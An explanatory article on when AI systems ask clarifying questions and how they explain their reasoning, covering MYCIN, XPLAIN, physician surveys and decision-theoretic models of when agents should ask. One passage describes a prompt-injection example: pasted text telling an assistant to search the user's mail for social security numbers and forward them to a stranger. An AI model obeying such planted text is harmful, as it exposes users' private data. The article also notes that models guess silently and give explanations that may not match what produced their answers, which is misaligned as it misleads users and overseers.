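# How AI Systems Ask for Clarification and Explain Their Reasoning While Solving Problems

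## Solving in one pass and solving with the user

An AI system can solve a problem in one pass or interactively. In one-pass solving, it takes the problem as given and returns a solution without consulting the user. In interactive solving, it can stop during the work to ask the user for information, a choice or a confirmation. In both cases, the system may also show its reasoning as it works or explain its answer afterwards. Assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, work in both ways, sometimes within a single conversation.

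The difference matters because people often state their problems incompletely. An underspecified request omits something the right solution depends on, or leaves it ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats such requests as a common difficulty for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps. The gap may become apparent only after the work has started. In one of the paper's retail examples, the agent asks the customer a question only after its first attempt to use a tool fails because it lacks information.

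An instruction can need clarification even when none of its words are ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which one person, the architect, tells another, the builder, what to build. Ambiguous wording was a poor predictor of when builders asked questions. They asked mostly about the aim of the task, for instance when an architect gave the colour and number of the blocks but forgot to say which way they should face.

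### Batch and interactive systems

Engineers distinguished between solving in one pass and solving with the user long before language models existed. A reasoning system, in the older sense, is a program that uses logic to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. In batch mode, the program took in all the available information at once and produced the best answer it could alone. In interactive mode, it asked the user questions or let the user guide the reasoning. *Automated reasoning and various applications*, a conference paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a reasoning program called ITP that could run in either mode and that more than 100 institutions were using in the mid-1980s.

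REDUCE, a system for manipulating mathematical formulas, had the two modes even earlier, and its documentation has described them in nearly the same words since the 1970s. When REDUCE runs interactively and encounters an ambiguity, such as a variable whose type the user forgot to declare, it asks the user for the correct interpretation. In batch mode, stopping would force the user to resubmit the whole job, so REDUCE makes what its *Commands for Interactive Use* calls "the most obvious guess of your intentions" and continues.

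A REDUCE user could turn the questioning on or off with a flag, so the mode was set for each run rather than fixed in the program. Language models nearly got the same switch. The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, described a setting named "interactive" that was still being developed (OpenAI, 2024). With the setting on, which was the default, the model would be chatty and ask clarifying questions, and with it off, the model would return the requested content and little else.

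A model that never consults the user is solving in one pass, even if it reasons for an hour, discards several plans, searches the web and tests its own output. The extra work improves its solution to the problem as it has interpreted it. Reasoning can also reveal that a request has two readings, and can make one seem likelier, but if everything the model has access to fits both, more reasoning won't settle which one the user meant. One-pass solving still suits many requests. Someone who wants the roots of an equation, for example, has usually supplied everything the system needs, so a question would only delay the answer.

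A system that is free to ask questions may find nothing worth asking, and its run then looks exactly like one-pass solving. The difference appears when the same system gets both complete and incomplete requests. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) therefore tests models on 425 questions with a single interpretation and 575 with several. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on deliberately underspecified tasks. In one of its examples, a model given full instructions for filtering bank transactions finished and reported success, but when part of the instructions was missing, it asked which company to look for, where to put the output and in what format.

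### A sales report by quarter

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for a report of the company's sales by quarter. The agent can open the sales database and the shared files. The company's fiscal year begins in February, so fiscal and calendar quarters cover different months, and the manager has not said which to use. Either choice gives a tidy table with correct sums.

The agent can ask whether the quarters should follow the calendar year or the fiscal year. This is a clarifying question, meaning a question to the user whose answer would change what the system does. "Who is the report for?" would also be one if the agent would use calendar quarters for an outside bank and fiscal quarters for the board, but not if it would produce the same table for any reader.

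If the agent has instead already settled on fiscal quarters and asks the manager whether that is all right, it is making a confirmation request, which seeks reassurance that a step it already intends to take is wanted. The distinction is less clear than the two definitions suggest, because a "no" would also change what the agent does. But a "yes" leaves the agent's plan unchanged, whereas either answer to the clarifying question supplies information the agent lacked. Confirmation can still be worth having, most obviously before a step that is hard to undo, such as sending the report to customers. It can also save the user effort. Some of the human builders in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* interrupted a string of instructions to propose the pattern they expected, which could spare the architect from giving the rest. The language models in the comparison did not do this.

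The agent may also see two ways of doing the same job. It could query the live database, which is slow but includes this morning's orders, or use last night's export, which is quick but slightly out of date. Asking the manager to choose between these approaches is a kind of clarifying question by the definition above, but the missing information is different. The manager probably knows which quarters the report needs, but has probably never thought about database exports and may form a preference only after the agent explains the drawbacks of each option.

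Finally, the agent can use fiscal quarters and write above the table that the quarters follow the financial year, beginning in February. This is a stated assumption, a guess about what the user wants that the system announces and then acts on without waiting for a reply. It fits within one-pass solving. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a developer who wants code translated into JavaScript and wants only valid code back. The recommended reply begins with a code comment saying that the program will run in the Node.js environment. OpenAI marks asking which environment the developer has in mind as a violation. The recommended reply works roughly like REDUCE's batch mode, but with the guess written down.

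The remaining option is to guess without telling the user. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that language models often commit to a single interpretation of an underspecified query and give confidently wrong answers. In the sales case, the manager would receive a table with four columns labeled by quarter and no sign that the agent had guessed. Whether the agent should have asked depends on how much trouble the question causes and on the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a fact before acting.

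### Cases near the border

Many agents show the user a plan before they start. In an OpenAI example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything. The recommended reply lists flights, which the assistant assumes should be non-stop, along with three nights in the hotel, transfers, a total budget of $4,000, and a 24-hour deadline for completing all reservations. It then invites corrections and asks whether to start booking. The user gave neither the budget nor the deadline, so these are also assumptions. This is interactive solving because the assistant waits for the user's reply. If it showed the same list and began booking at once, it would be solving in one pass with stated assumptions.

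A plan helps only if it is specific where the request was vague. The sales manager can correct "group sales by fiscal quarter" if the request meant calendar quarters, but will approve "group sales by quarter" without clarifying which kind was meant.

These examples describe intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Model Spec is partly a target and that the company's models do not yet follow it fully.

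Closing questions are harder to classify. If an agent delivers the finished report and adds, "Would you like me to continue with a regional breakdown?", it is offering further work, and the report is complete even if the manager ignores the question. If the agent stops after two quarters and asks whether to continue, it is making a confirmation request, and a rather pointless one, because the manager already asked for the whole report. REDUCE had a more sensible equivalent, because the user chose where to stop. A user could put a PAUSE command into a file of instructions, and the program would halt at that point and print "CONT?".

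An invitation to correct falls between an offer and a question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and asks the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. This is a stated assumption, because the answer is complete unless the guess was wrong.

These distinctions affect published results. *Knowing but Not Showing* uses a judging model that marks a response as asking if it contains any clarifying question, even when it also contains an answer. A full sales table followed by "Did you mean calendar quarters?" therefore counts as asking, although the agent never waited for a reply. In *AM-Bench*, another model searched the records of each run for explicit requests for information, and the researchers audited its labels. Reports of completion did not count. In one run that did count, the agent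 first inspected the files and then, in its final message, asked for the goal, the deliverable and the last action to take. Two studies could therefore report different rates of asking for the same behaviour without either being wrong. In many tests, the system's questions are also answered by a simulated user, a program that plays the user.

The last awkward case is an agent that looks up the answer instead of asking the user. It opens last year's sales reports, sees that they all use fiscal quarters, and uses them too. This is solving in one pass, because the agent has not consulted the user, and it may well be the better course. OpenAI wants its models to try the context and trusted sources such as files before asking the user. A question about "the roster of the giants" could refer to either of two American teams or a Japanese one, so a model should ordinarily ask which the user means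 or cover all three. If the model's stored memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco Giants, it can answer without asking.

However, old files are evidence of what somebody wanted at the time. This year's report may be for a lender that compares companies by calendar quarter. Checking the files makes the agent's guess better informed, but it is still a guess, and the manager can catch a mistake only if the agent mentions where the choice came from.

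### What the user may learn about the reasoning

Several different kinds of text are called explanations. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces on the way to its answer. While working on the sales report, a model might note that the request leaves the quarter unspecified, record its search through old files, misread a column, correct the mistake and settle on fiscal quarters. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard problems that involve calculation, and newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. OpenAI removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models" when it revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Since models learn to write reasoning traces because doing so leads to right answers, there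 is no particular reason to expect the traces to suit a reader.

Some products therefore show the user a reasoning summary, a shortened and rewritten version of the trace, instead of the trace itself. An example is "Checked earlier reports and grouped sales by fiscal quarter." The summary can safely omit the misread column, but it can also omit that the agent noticed the request was ambiguous, which is what the manager needed to know.

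An after-the-fact explanation is one that the system writes after it has reached an answer. Suppose the manager asks why the report uses fiscal quarters, and the agent replies that internal reports normally do. That may be true of the company but not the reason for the agent's choice. The agent may have copied the layout of the first file it opened. A two-sided explanation is an after-the-fact explanation that argues both for and against the answer. Here the agent might say that fiscal quarters match the budget, but that calendar quarters would make it easier to compare the company with its competitors.

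People judge these texts by at least three standards, which are easily confused: faithfulness, or the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the answer; whether the reader can understand it; and whether it helps the reader judge the answer. A long trace full of abbreviations could be faithful but nearly unreadable. The remark about internal reports is clear but may be false as an account of what happened. A note listing the months in each column doesn't describe the agent's reasoning, but it lets the manager quickly see whether the table is the right one. A mathematical proof is useful in the same way, since a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it.

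Helping users judge answers matters because they can err by accepting wrong answers, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting right ones. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors, so a user who distrusts everything does not achieve it. A fluent argument for fiscal quarters could make the manager more confident in the wrong table, even if the explanation is faithful. For example, "I followed last year's reports" may be exactly what the system did and sound like a good reason, even if following those reports is a mistake this year.

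### Why questions need reasons

A user can answer a question well only if they see why the agent is asking. If an agent preparing a sales report asks "Fiscal or calendar?", a manager who has never had to think about the difference may just pick one to get the report done. If the agent adds that January's sales fall into a different quarter under each scheme, the manager knows what the answer will change.

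A confirmation request that doesn't explain why it is being made can be dangerous. OpenAI describes a user who pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for an email summarising it for colleagues. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger's address. A user thinking about productivity tips would probably say yes to a bare "Shall I go ahead?" OpenAI recommends that the assistant draft the summary, point out the odd instruction, and ask whether the user really wants this or copied malicious text by accident. For sensitive or irreversible actions in general, OpenAI says the confirmation request should make clear what information will be sent, who will receive it, and whether the recipient looks trustworthy or the request unusual.

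Assumptions reverse this dependence, because a user can correct them only if the system shows them. The comment about Node.js lets a developer who works in another environment object before running the code. The sales manager needs the line above the table for the same reason. Designers of much older programs had also seen that users need access to a program's reasoning. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, let a doctor respond to a question by asking the reason for it.

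## Early reasoning programs that asked questions and explained them

MYCIN advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to give. A team at Stanford University built it as an expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge collected from specialists. The physician answered numbered questions about the patient and could type WHY in reply to any of them. The team published MYCIN's rules and transcripts, along with long accounts of its shortcomings, so readers can still trace how a question arose and where its explanation came from.

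### How MYCIN arrived at a question

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it started from a goal, such as identifying an organism grown from the patient's blood, and looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal. To use a rule, it had to determine whether the conditions in the "if" part held. A condition it could not yet settle became a new goal with its own list of rules, and the process repeated until MYCIN reached a fact that only the physician could supply.

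Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation that shows the method at work. Three rules, slightly simplified, are enough to follow it:

- Rule 009: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, it is probably *Neisseria* (0.8).
- Rule 003: if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism matches a member of its category on certain properties, it is probably that member (0.9).
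- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, its category is probably Enterobacteriaceae (0.8), the family that includes *E. coli*.

The numbers express how strongly the specialists believed the conclusion when the conditions definitely held, with 1 meaning certainty.

MYCIN's goal is to identify the organism. It first asks the physician, because a laboratory may already have reported the identity. If the physician doesn't know, MYCIN turns to its rules. Rule 009 fails because this organism is a rod. Rule 003 could still apply, since blood is normally sterile, but it depends on the organism's category, which is still unknown. Finding the category therefore becomes a goal, and Rule 037 could supply it. Three of that rule's four conditions are already settled. The fourth is whether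 the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN has no rule for working that out, so it asks the physician in question 15.

If the physician answers no, Rule 037 succeeds and MYCIN can return to Rule 003 with a category to work from. If the answer is yes, Rule 037 fails and MYCIN has to get the category another way. This is a clarifying question because the answer changes what the program does next. Unlike "calendar or fiscal quarters?", however, it asks for a fact about the patient. What the physician wants from MYCIN is never in doubt, because MYCIN did only one job.

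The team also decided when MYCIN should ask and when it should infer. MYCIN asked the physician for laboratory results first and tried to infer them only if the physician had no answer. For matters that a clinician would also have to infer, such as whether an organism was merely a contaminant, it tried its rules first and asked only if they failed to settle the question. It stored each reply so that it would not ask for the same fact twice. A physician could answer UNKNOWN or attach a degree of certainty to an answer.

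MYCIN avoided open questions where it could. A physician might answer "What is the infectious disease diagnosis?" with a sentence that a 1970s program could hardly interpret, so MYCIN asked whether there was evidence of meningitis and expected a yes or a no. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team's own account of why the program did not reach the clinic, they chose backward chaining in large part to avoid interpreting free English. As a result, a physician who knew the crucial fact from the start could not enter it until MYCIN asked for it.

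### WHY and HOW

When the physician typed WHY in reply to question 15, MYCIN first restated how it had interpreted the query, as asking why it mattered whether the infection was acquired in hospital. It then explained that it was trying to determine the organism's category. It listed the three conditions of Rule 037 that it had already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow if that one held. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level and explained that Rule 003 used the category to identify the organism.

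HOW traced the reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY, letting the physician ask how MYCIN had established any of the numbered statements in a WHY reply. For the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027, which supported that conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.8 and a competing one with 0.2. For the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. A physician who had answered that question incorrectly could go back and change the answer.

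MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both read from a record called the history tree, which the program built during the consultation. Each point in the tree was a goal, stored with the question asked or the rules tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any rule failed. MYCIN moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. It translated rules into English by filling in templates, which was manageable because the team had written all the rules from 60 building blocks. MYCIN could also use the record to explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it replied that Rule 033 could have led to streptococcus but required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

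The commands began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis expanded this into WHY, the history tree and HOW while working on TEIRESIAS, the program that became his thesis.

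MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design, because the program printed the rule it was using. If a specialist edited Rule 037, the next explanation that used it changed too. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this approach with "canned" text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. If someone changes the code but forgets to update the text, the explanation may no longer match what the program does.

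The guarantee did not cover MYCIN's explanations of how it chose which rule to try and when. The explanation routines read the rules but not the code that made this choice. Programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the routines by hand, so these explanations could go out of date in the same way as canned text.

### What the rules left out

The WHY command treated every "why" as a request for the goal that a question served, but a physician might mean something else, such as why anyone should believe the rule. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes how Clancey met this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. He had expected to reuse the explanation facility, but it offered students surprisingly little.

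One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason, and MYCIN could reach the right recommendation without it. But a physician has to know the reason to recognise when to break the rule, such as when tetracycline would stop an infection that might otherwise kill the child.

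A reader also could not tell from a printed rule what kind of knowledge it contained. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team's closing assessment, lists chance associations, statistical correlations, causes and definitions among the things that MYCIN represented in the same form.

Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical evidence. The rule linking alcoholism to certain meningitis bacteria required the patient to be over 17. Clancey explains that this condition kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. When MYCIN printed the rule as an explanation, it accurately showed the conditions the program used, but listing age alongside drinking misleadingly suggested that age was also evidence for the bacteria.

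MYCIN also lacked a strategy for ordering its questions. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because alcoholism appeared in Rule 535 and steroids in Rule 543. In one transcript, it asks about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, then drinking, and a few questions later about ear infections and burns. A physician would normally ask questions to test a suspicion, but the timing of MYCIN's questions often depended on rule numbers.

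MYCIN followed a sensible high-level plan. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. But the rule writers had built this plan into the order of the rules' conditions, so the explanation routines had no access to it.

Clancey found that physicians often could not justify the rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. They had stopped needing the intermediate steps behind those rules. He also describes a teaching aid that shows an explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose. Research had discredited this explanation, but it helped students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis.

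To fix this, Clancey stored the missing knowledge separately. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that an alcoholic patient has weakened defences and may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. NEOMYCIN, a larger rebuilding, also made the strategy explicit. It took many hours of work with the people who wrote the original rules to recover what they had meant. Clancey later recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought it would have been more accurate to call them "our representations" of what three named doctors knew.

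### Recording the reasons while writing the program

Swartout found the same gap in a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask him aloud any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout gave an explanation that the program could not have given: the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

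The program could report which step of its procedure it was carrying out. When a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. Swartout compares the program to someone who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. The programmers knew the reasons for the steps when they wrote the code, but the code ran correctly without those reasons.

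His solution, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the adviser and record how it did so. This writing program started from two stores of knowledge. One held causal facts, for example that low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The other held general principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose when a patient has a finding that adds to a danger the drug also poses. The writing program matched this principle against the facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and produced a check and a dose reduction for each. It stored every step in a tree that ran from "administer digitalis" down to the simplest operations.

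A physician who asked why XPLAIN asked for the potassium level got a medical reason. The reply said that the program was anticipating digitalis poisoning, traced how low potassium leads to fibrillation, noted that digitalis acts in the same direction, and ended with the resulting reduction in dose. If the physician then asked about calcium, the reply was shorter and pointed out the parallel with potassium. XPLAIN also left out bookkeeping steps that the older program had listed in full, because XPLAIN's principles marked them as programming details.

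XPLAIN's justifications accurately described how the digitalis adviser had been written, just as MYCIN's explanations accurately described how MYCIN ran. Their medical accuracy depended on the causal facts about the heart that people had entered. The method was also demanding because it needed a program that could write other programs, and Swartout's version reproduced major portions of the adviser but not all of it.

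His trial also revealed a problem that XPLAIN did not address. When the old adviser asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, a user hesitated. The patient's kidneys were working abnormally but not getting better or worse, and the user was unsure whether that counted as "stable." The user needed the program to clarify what its question meant, and an explanation of why it was asking would not have helped.

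### What users asked for and what they accepted

The builders of these systems believed that physicians would reject advice they could not examine. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) tested this belief in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* by surveying 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 had not registered and were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

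The physicians rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at an average of 1.42, and disagreed about it less than about any other item. Being available at any time and place came second, at 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

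The ratings don't show that physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy. The accuracy statements required perfection, which no human consultant offers either, whereas the one on explanation required only that a program be able to explain itself. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with the explanation statement. They came from around a single medical centre, and more than half had signed up for a course taught by people who built such systems. The survey is clear enough evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but it could not show how explanations would affect their decisions.

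Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether explanations make users more willing to accept a system's advice. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which could provide a trace of its reasoning, a justification, or an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most. This result fits Clancey and Swartout's complaint, made on other grounds, about reasoning traces like those MYCIN's WHY command provided.

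Twenty auditors is a small sample, and their greater acceptance of the advice could mean overreliance, depending on how often the advice they accepted was wrong. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to extend to other fields where judgments have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive justification for a wrong answer could do the most harm in those fields, because users have little else to judge the answer by.

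Despite MYCIN's explanations, physicians never used it routinely, and much of the reason was the work of answering its questions. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes how a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour. Funding was also short and two of the team's medical specialists were leaving, but the team says it decided not to go ahead because it expected physicians to reject the system. That expectation was never tested, because the team did not carry out the ward trial it had originally planned.

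The group's next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy, largely gave up the question-and-answer session. It showed physicians a screen version of the form they already filled in by hand. They could enter items in any order and leave most of them blank, except two blood counts and any recent radiation treatment, which were essential to choosing the therapy. ONCOCIN worked out its recommendation while they typed. A visit to the terminal took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork. The Stanford cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981.

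### What carries over to language models

Language models have removed the constraint that made MYCIN's sessions long. A user can describe the whole problem in ordinary English at the start, and the model can then ask about whatever is missing. An agent with access to the laboratory's records does not have to ask for test results.

An agent can give a good WHY reply in almost the same form, telling the user what it has established, what is still unresolved and what would follow from the user's answer. The difference between a trace and a justification also applies to agents.

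A language model's explanations lack MYCIN's guarantee of faithfulness because the model has no chain of rules to read out. It produces each word by calculating with billions of learned numbers, and nobody can point to the few that do the job of Rule 037. When a user asks why it asked a question, the model generates new text. That text can easily include the medical justification MYCIN lacked, because the connection between tetracycline and children's teeth appears many times in the medical writing used to train such a model. But nothing in how the model works ensures that the reason it gives is the one that led to the question, so researchers have to test whether the two match.

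An agent's closest equivalent to a history tree is its action log, which records the files it opened, the commands it ran and the answers the user gave. The agent can still use the log to reply truthfully, "You said so". The log can also show that the agent opened last year's sales reports before it chose fiscal quarters, but not that the reports were the reason for that choice.

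## When a question is worth asking: decision theory and developers' rules

The agent preparing the sales report can guess which quarters the manager means, or it can ask. The better choice depends on how likely each reading is, how useful the report would be under each, and how much trouble a question would cause. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to combine these factors mathematically.

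### The value of a question

Say the probability that the manager wants fiscal quarters is 0.6. A report with the right quarters is worth 100, and one with the wrong quarters is worth 20 because the manager can still use some of it. These values can be in dollars or minutes of the manager's time, as long as the burden of a question is in the same unit.

If the agent guesses, it should pick fiscal quarters, and the expected value of the report is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the report is worth 100 either way. The value of information is the difference, 32, so the question is worth asking if its drawbacks add up to less than that. These include the interruption, the manager's time reading and replying, and any delay while the agent waits.

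A quicker calculation gives the same figure. An answer improves the report only if the guess would have been wrong. That happens with probability 0.4, and the report then gains 80, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 80 = 32. If last year's files raise the probability of fiscal quarters to 0.95, the limit falls to 0.05 × 80 = 4, and even a short interruption may outweigh that gain.

An agent can therefore be very unsure and still be right not to ask. Suppose it has no idea whether the manager prefers amounts in dollars or in thousands of dollars, and the wrong choice would lower the report's worth by only 2. Asking is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the report is going to a lender, and the wrong quarters would lower its worth by 1,000, asking is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 even when the agent is 95% sure that the manager wants fiscal quarters.

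The agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which reduces the benefit of asking first. Suppose a note above the table leads the manager to notice a wrong choice three times out of four, and a corrected report is worth 85 because it arrives late. A wrong guess is then worth 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 20 = 68.75 on average instead of 20, and proceeding without asking is worth 87.5 instead of 68. Asking first now gains only 12.5. The note helps only if someone can still repair the mistake, so it comes too late if the agent sends the table straight to customers.

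### Acting, confirming or staying silent

A confirmation request needs a slightly different calculation, because the agent already has a step in mind. Let p be the probability that the user wants the step, L the loss if the agent takes an unwanted step, and c the loss from asking. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the loss is only c, because the user stops the step if it is unwanted. The agent should therefore ask for confirmation when (1 − p)L is greater than c.

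Suppose the agent is 98 percent sure that the manager wants the finished report saved in a shared folder, and equally sure that the manager wants it emailed to customers. Asking about either action causes a loss of 10. Saving the file in the wrong folder causes a loss of 50, so the expected loss from not asking is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and the agent should just save it. Sending every customer an unwanted email causes a loss of 5,000, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, and the agent should ask. It should send the email without asking only if it is more than 1 − c/L = 99.8 percent sure, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from a wrong action.

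The rule matches the earlier calculation when a request has only two readings. A wrong guess about the quarters loses 80, and 0.4 × 80 is again 32. They no longer match when there are more than two possibilities. If the user answers "no" to "Shall I use fiscal quarters?", the agent knows to use calendar quarters, but after a "no" to "Shall I email the customers?" it still doesn't know who should get the report and may need to ask a second question.

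When nobody has requested a step, the agent can take it, ask about it or leave it alone. Eric Horvitz worked on this choice in 1999. As Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) note in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, he argued that software should use decision theory to decide when to act and when to engage the user.

The choice between acting, asking and staying silent depends on the same quantities plus G, the gain from a step the user turns out to want. Suppose the agent notices that regional directors might like a copy of the report. Sending a copy gains 20 (G) if it is welcome and loses 50 (L) if it isn't, while asking loses 5 (c). If p is the probability that the copy is welcome, asking is better than staying silent when pG > c, or p > 0.25, and sending the copy without asking is better than asking when (1 − p)L < c, or p > 0.9. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.9.

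The range in which asking is best shrinks as the user gets busier. If the penalty for asking is 10, asking is best only when p is between 0.5 and 0.8. For a very busy user, with a penalty above about 14, asking is never best, and the agent should send the copy if p is above 0.71 and otherwise say nothing.

### Searching, working or asking

An agent that lacks a fact can often look for it. Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model that includes this option, using the example of agents that each handle a purchase for a procurement manager. In each time period, an agent can search old records for the missing fact, do a part of the job that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question to the manager, who is available only in some periods. The question stays open until the manager answers it, but the agent can withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The model penalizes every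 period of delay and every search, notification and answer.

The agent does not know whether the records contain the fact at all. In this model p stands for the probability that they do, and α for the chance that a single search finds the fact if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

The top line is the probability that the fact is in the records, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The bottom line is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the fact isn't in the records or because they overlooked it.

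With p = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the first search succeeds with probability 0.40. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.13, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.03. The drop is steep because a search that finds four out of five existing notes would probably have found this one if it existed. A single failure therefore lowers the probability that the note exists from one half to one sixth. An agent with a less thorough search should be slower to give up.

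If the agent has no other work left, its best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. That number depends heavily on how much a notification disturbs the manager. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should ask at once when the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it is 3, after three when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

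Wang and colleagues prove that an agent sometimes should not put off its question, even when it has other work to do. In their illustration, a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The agent can ask a manager, who is available half the time. A single search settles whether the records contain the fact, and the probability that they do is taken to be one half. An agent that asks first still searches if the manager is away.

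| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do may as well search, since it would otherwise waste time waiting for a reply. If it has other work left, searching interrupts that work, but it can keep working while the manager answers. In the sales example, an agent that still has to clean the order data should send its question about quarters early and clean the data while it waits. This is more efficient, but the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

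The table's second row also assumes that the agent can withdraw a question. If submitting a question ended the search, the agent would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost to 3.55. That difference is small, but the manager also answers more questions when withdrawal is allowed, so comparing the designs by number of questions would make the better one look worse. Wang and colleagues advise managers not to judge agents only by how rarely they ask. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, an additional unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88 percent of the settings they examined.

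### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents in OpenAI's Codex. One is working on a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines the business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each question might be worth asking if its agent were the only one running, but answering one delays the answer to the other.

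A simple remedy would be to have each agent score its own question by urgency and have the person take the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score gives the best order in every case. Their example has three tasks:

- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75 percent chance of finding its missing fact.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10 percent chance.
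- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can supply its missing fact.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 against 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for 7.36 against 7.65. The order changes because A can probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. An agent that knows only its own task cannot work out which question the person should answer first.

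The proposed solution measures the demand on the person's attention by computing, for each pair of tasks, how much more the two cost when they share one person than when each has its own. If the person is available half the time and two stalled tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, the second task waits two periods longer on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. A central controller adds up these extra costs and picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Across 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial in which language-model agents carried out procurement tasks.

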